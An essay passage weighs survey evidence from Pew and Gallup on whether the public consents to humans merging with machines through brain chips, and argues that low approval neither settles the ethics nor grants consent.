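Supporters of merging would find it harder to claim that humanity had consented. The fifth of people willing to get brain chips could consent for themselves, but Americans who think the chips would be bad for society outnumber those who think they would be good by more than four to one. Supporters also can't treat approval of medical implants as approval of merging, since three times as many people favored implants for paralysis as for searching the internet.

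Public opinion could change, and a later majority in favor would deserve weight. It would be better evidence of consent if people formed their views before getting implants and while they could still refuse without losing their jobs. Americans also want some say over how brain chips are tested and used. In Pew's survey, 83% wanted enhancement chips tested to a higher standard than medical devices. About two-thirds thought the people getting the chips should play a major part in setting standards for their use, and 46% thought the companies making them should.

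Public opinion doesn't settle whether merging would be good. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people, but that low approval was no reason to think such marriages wrong.
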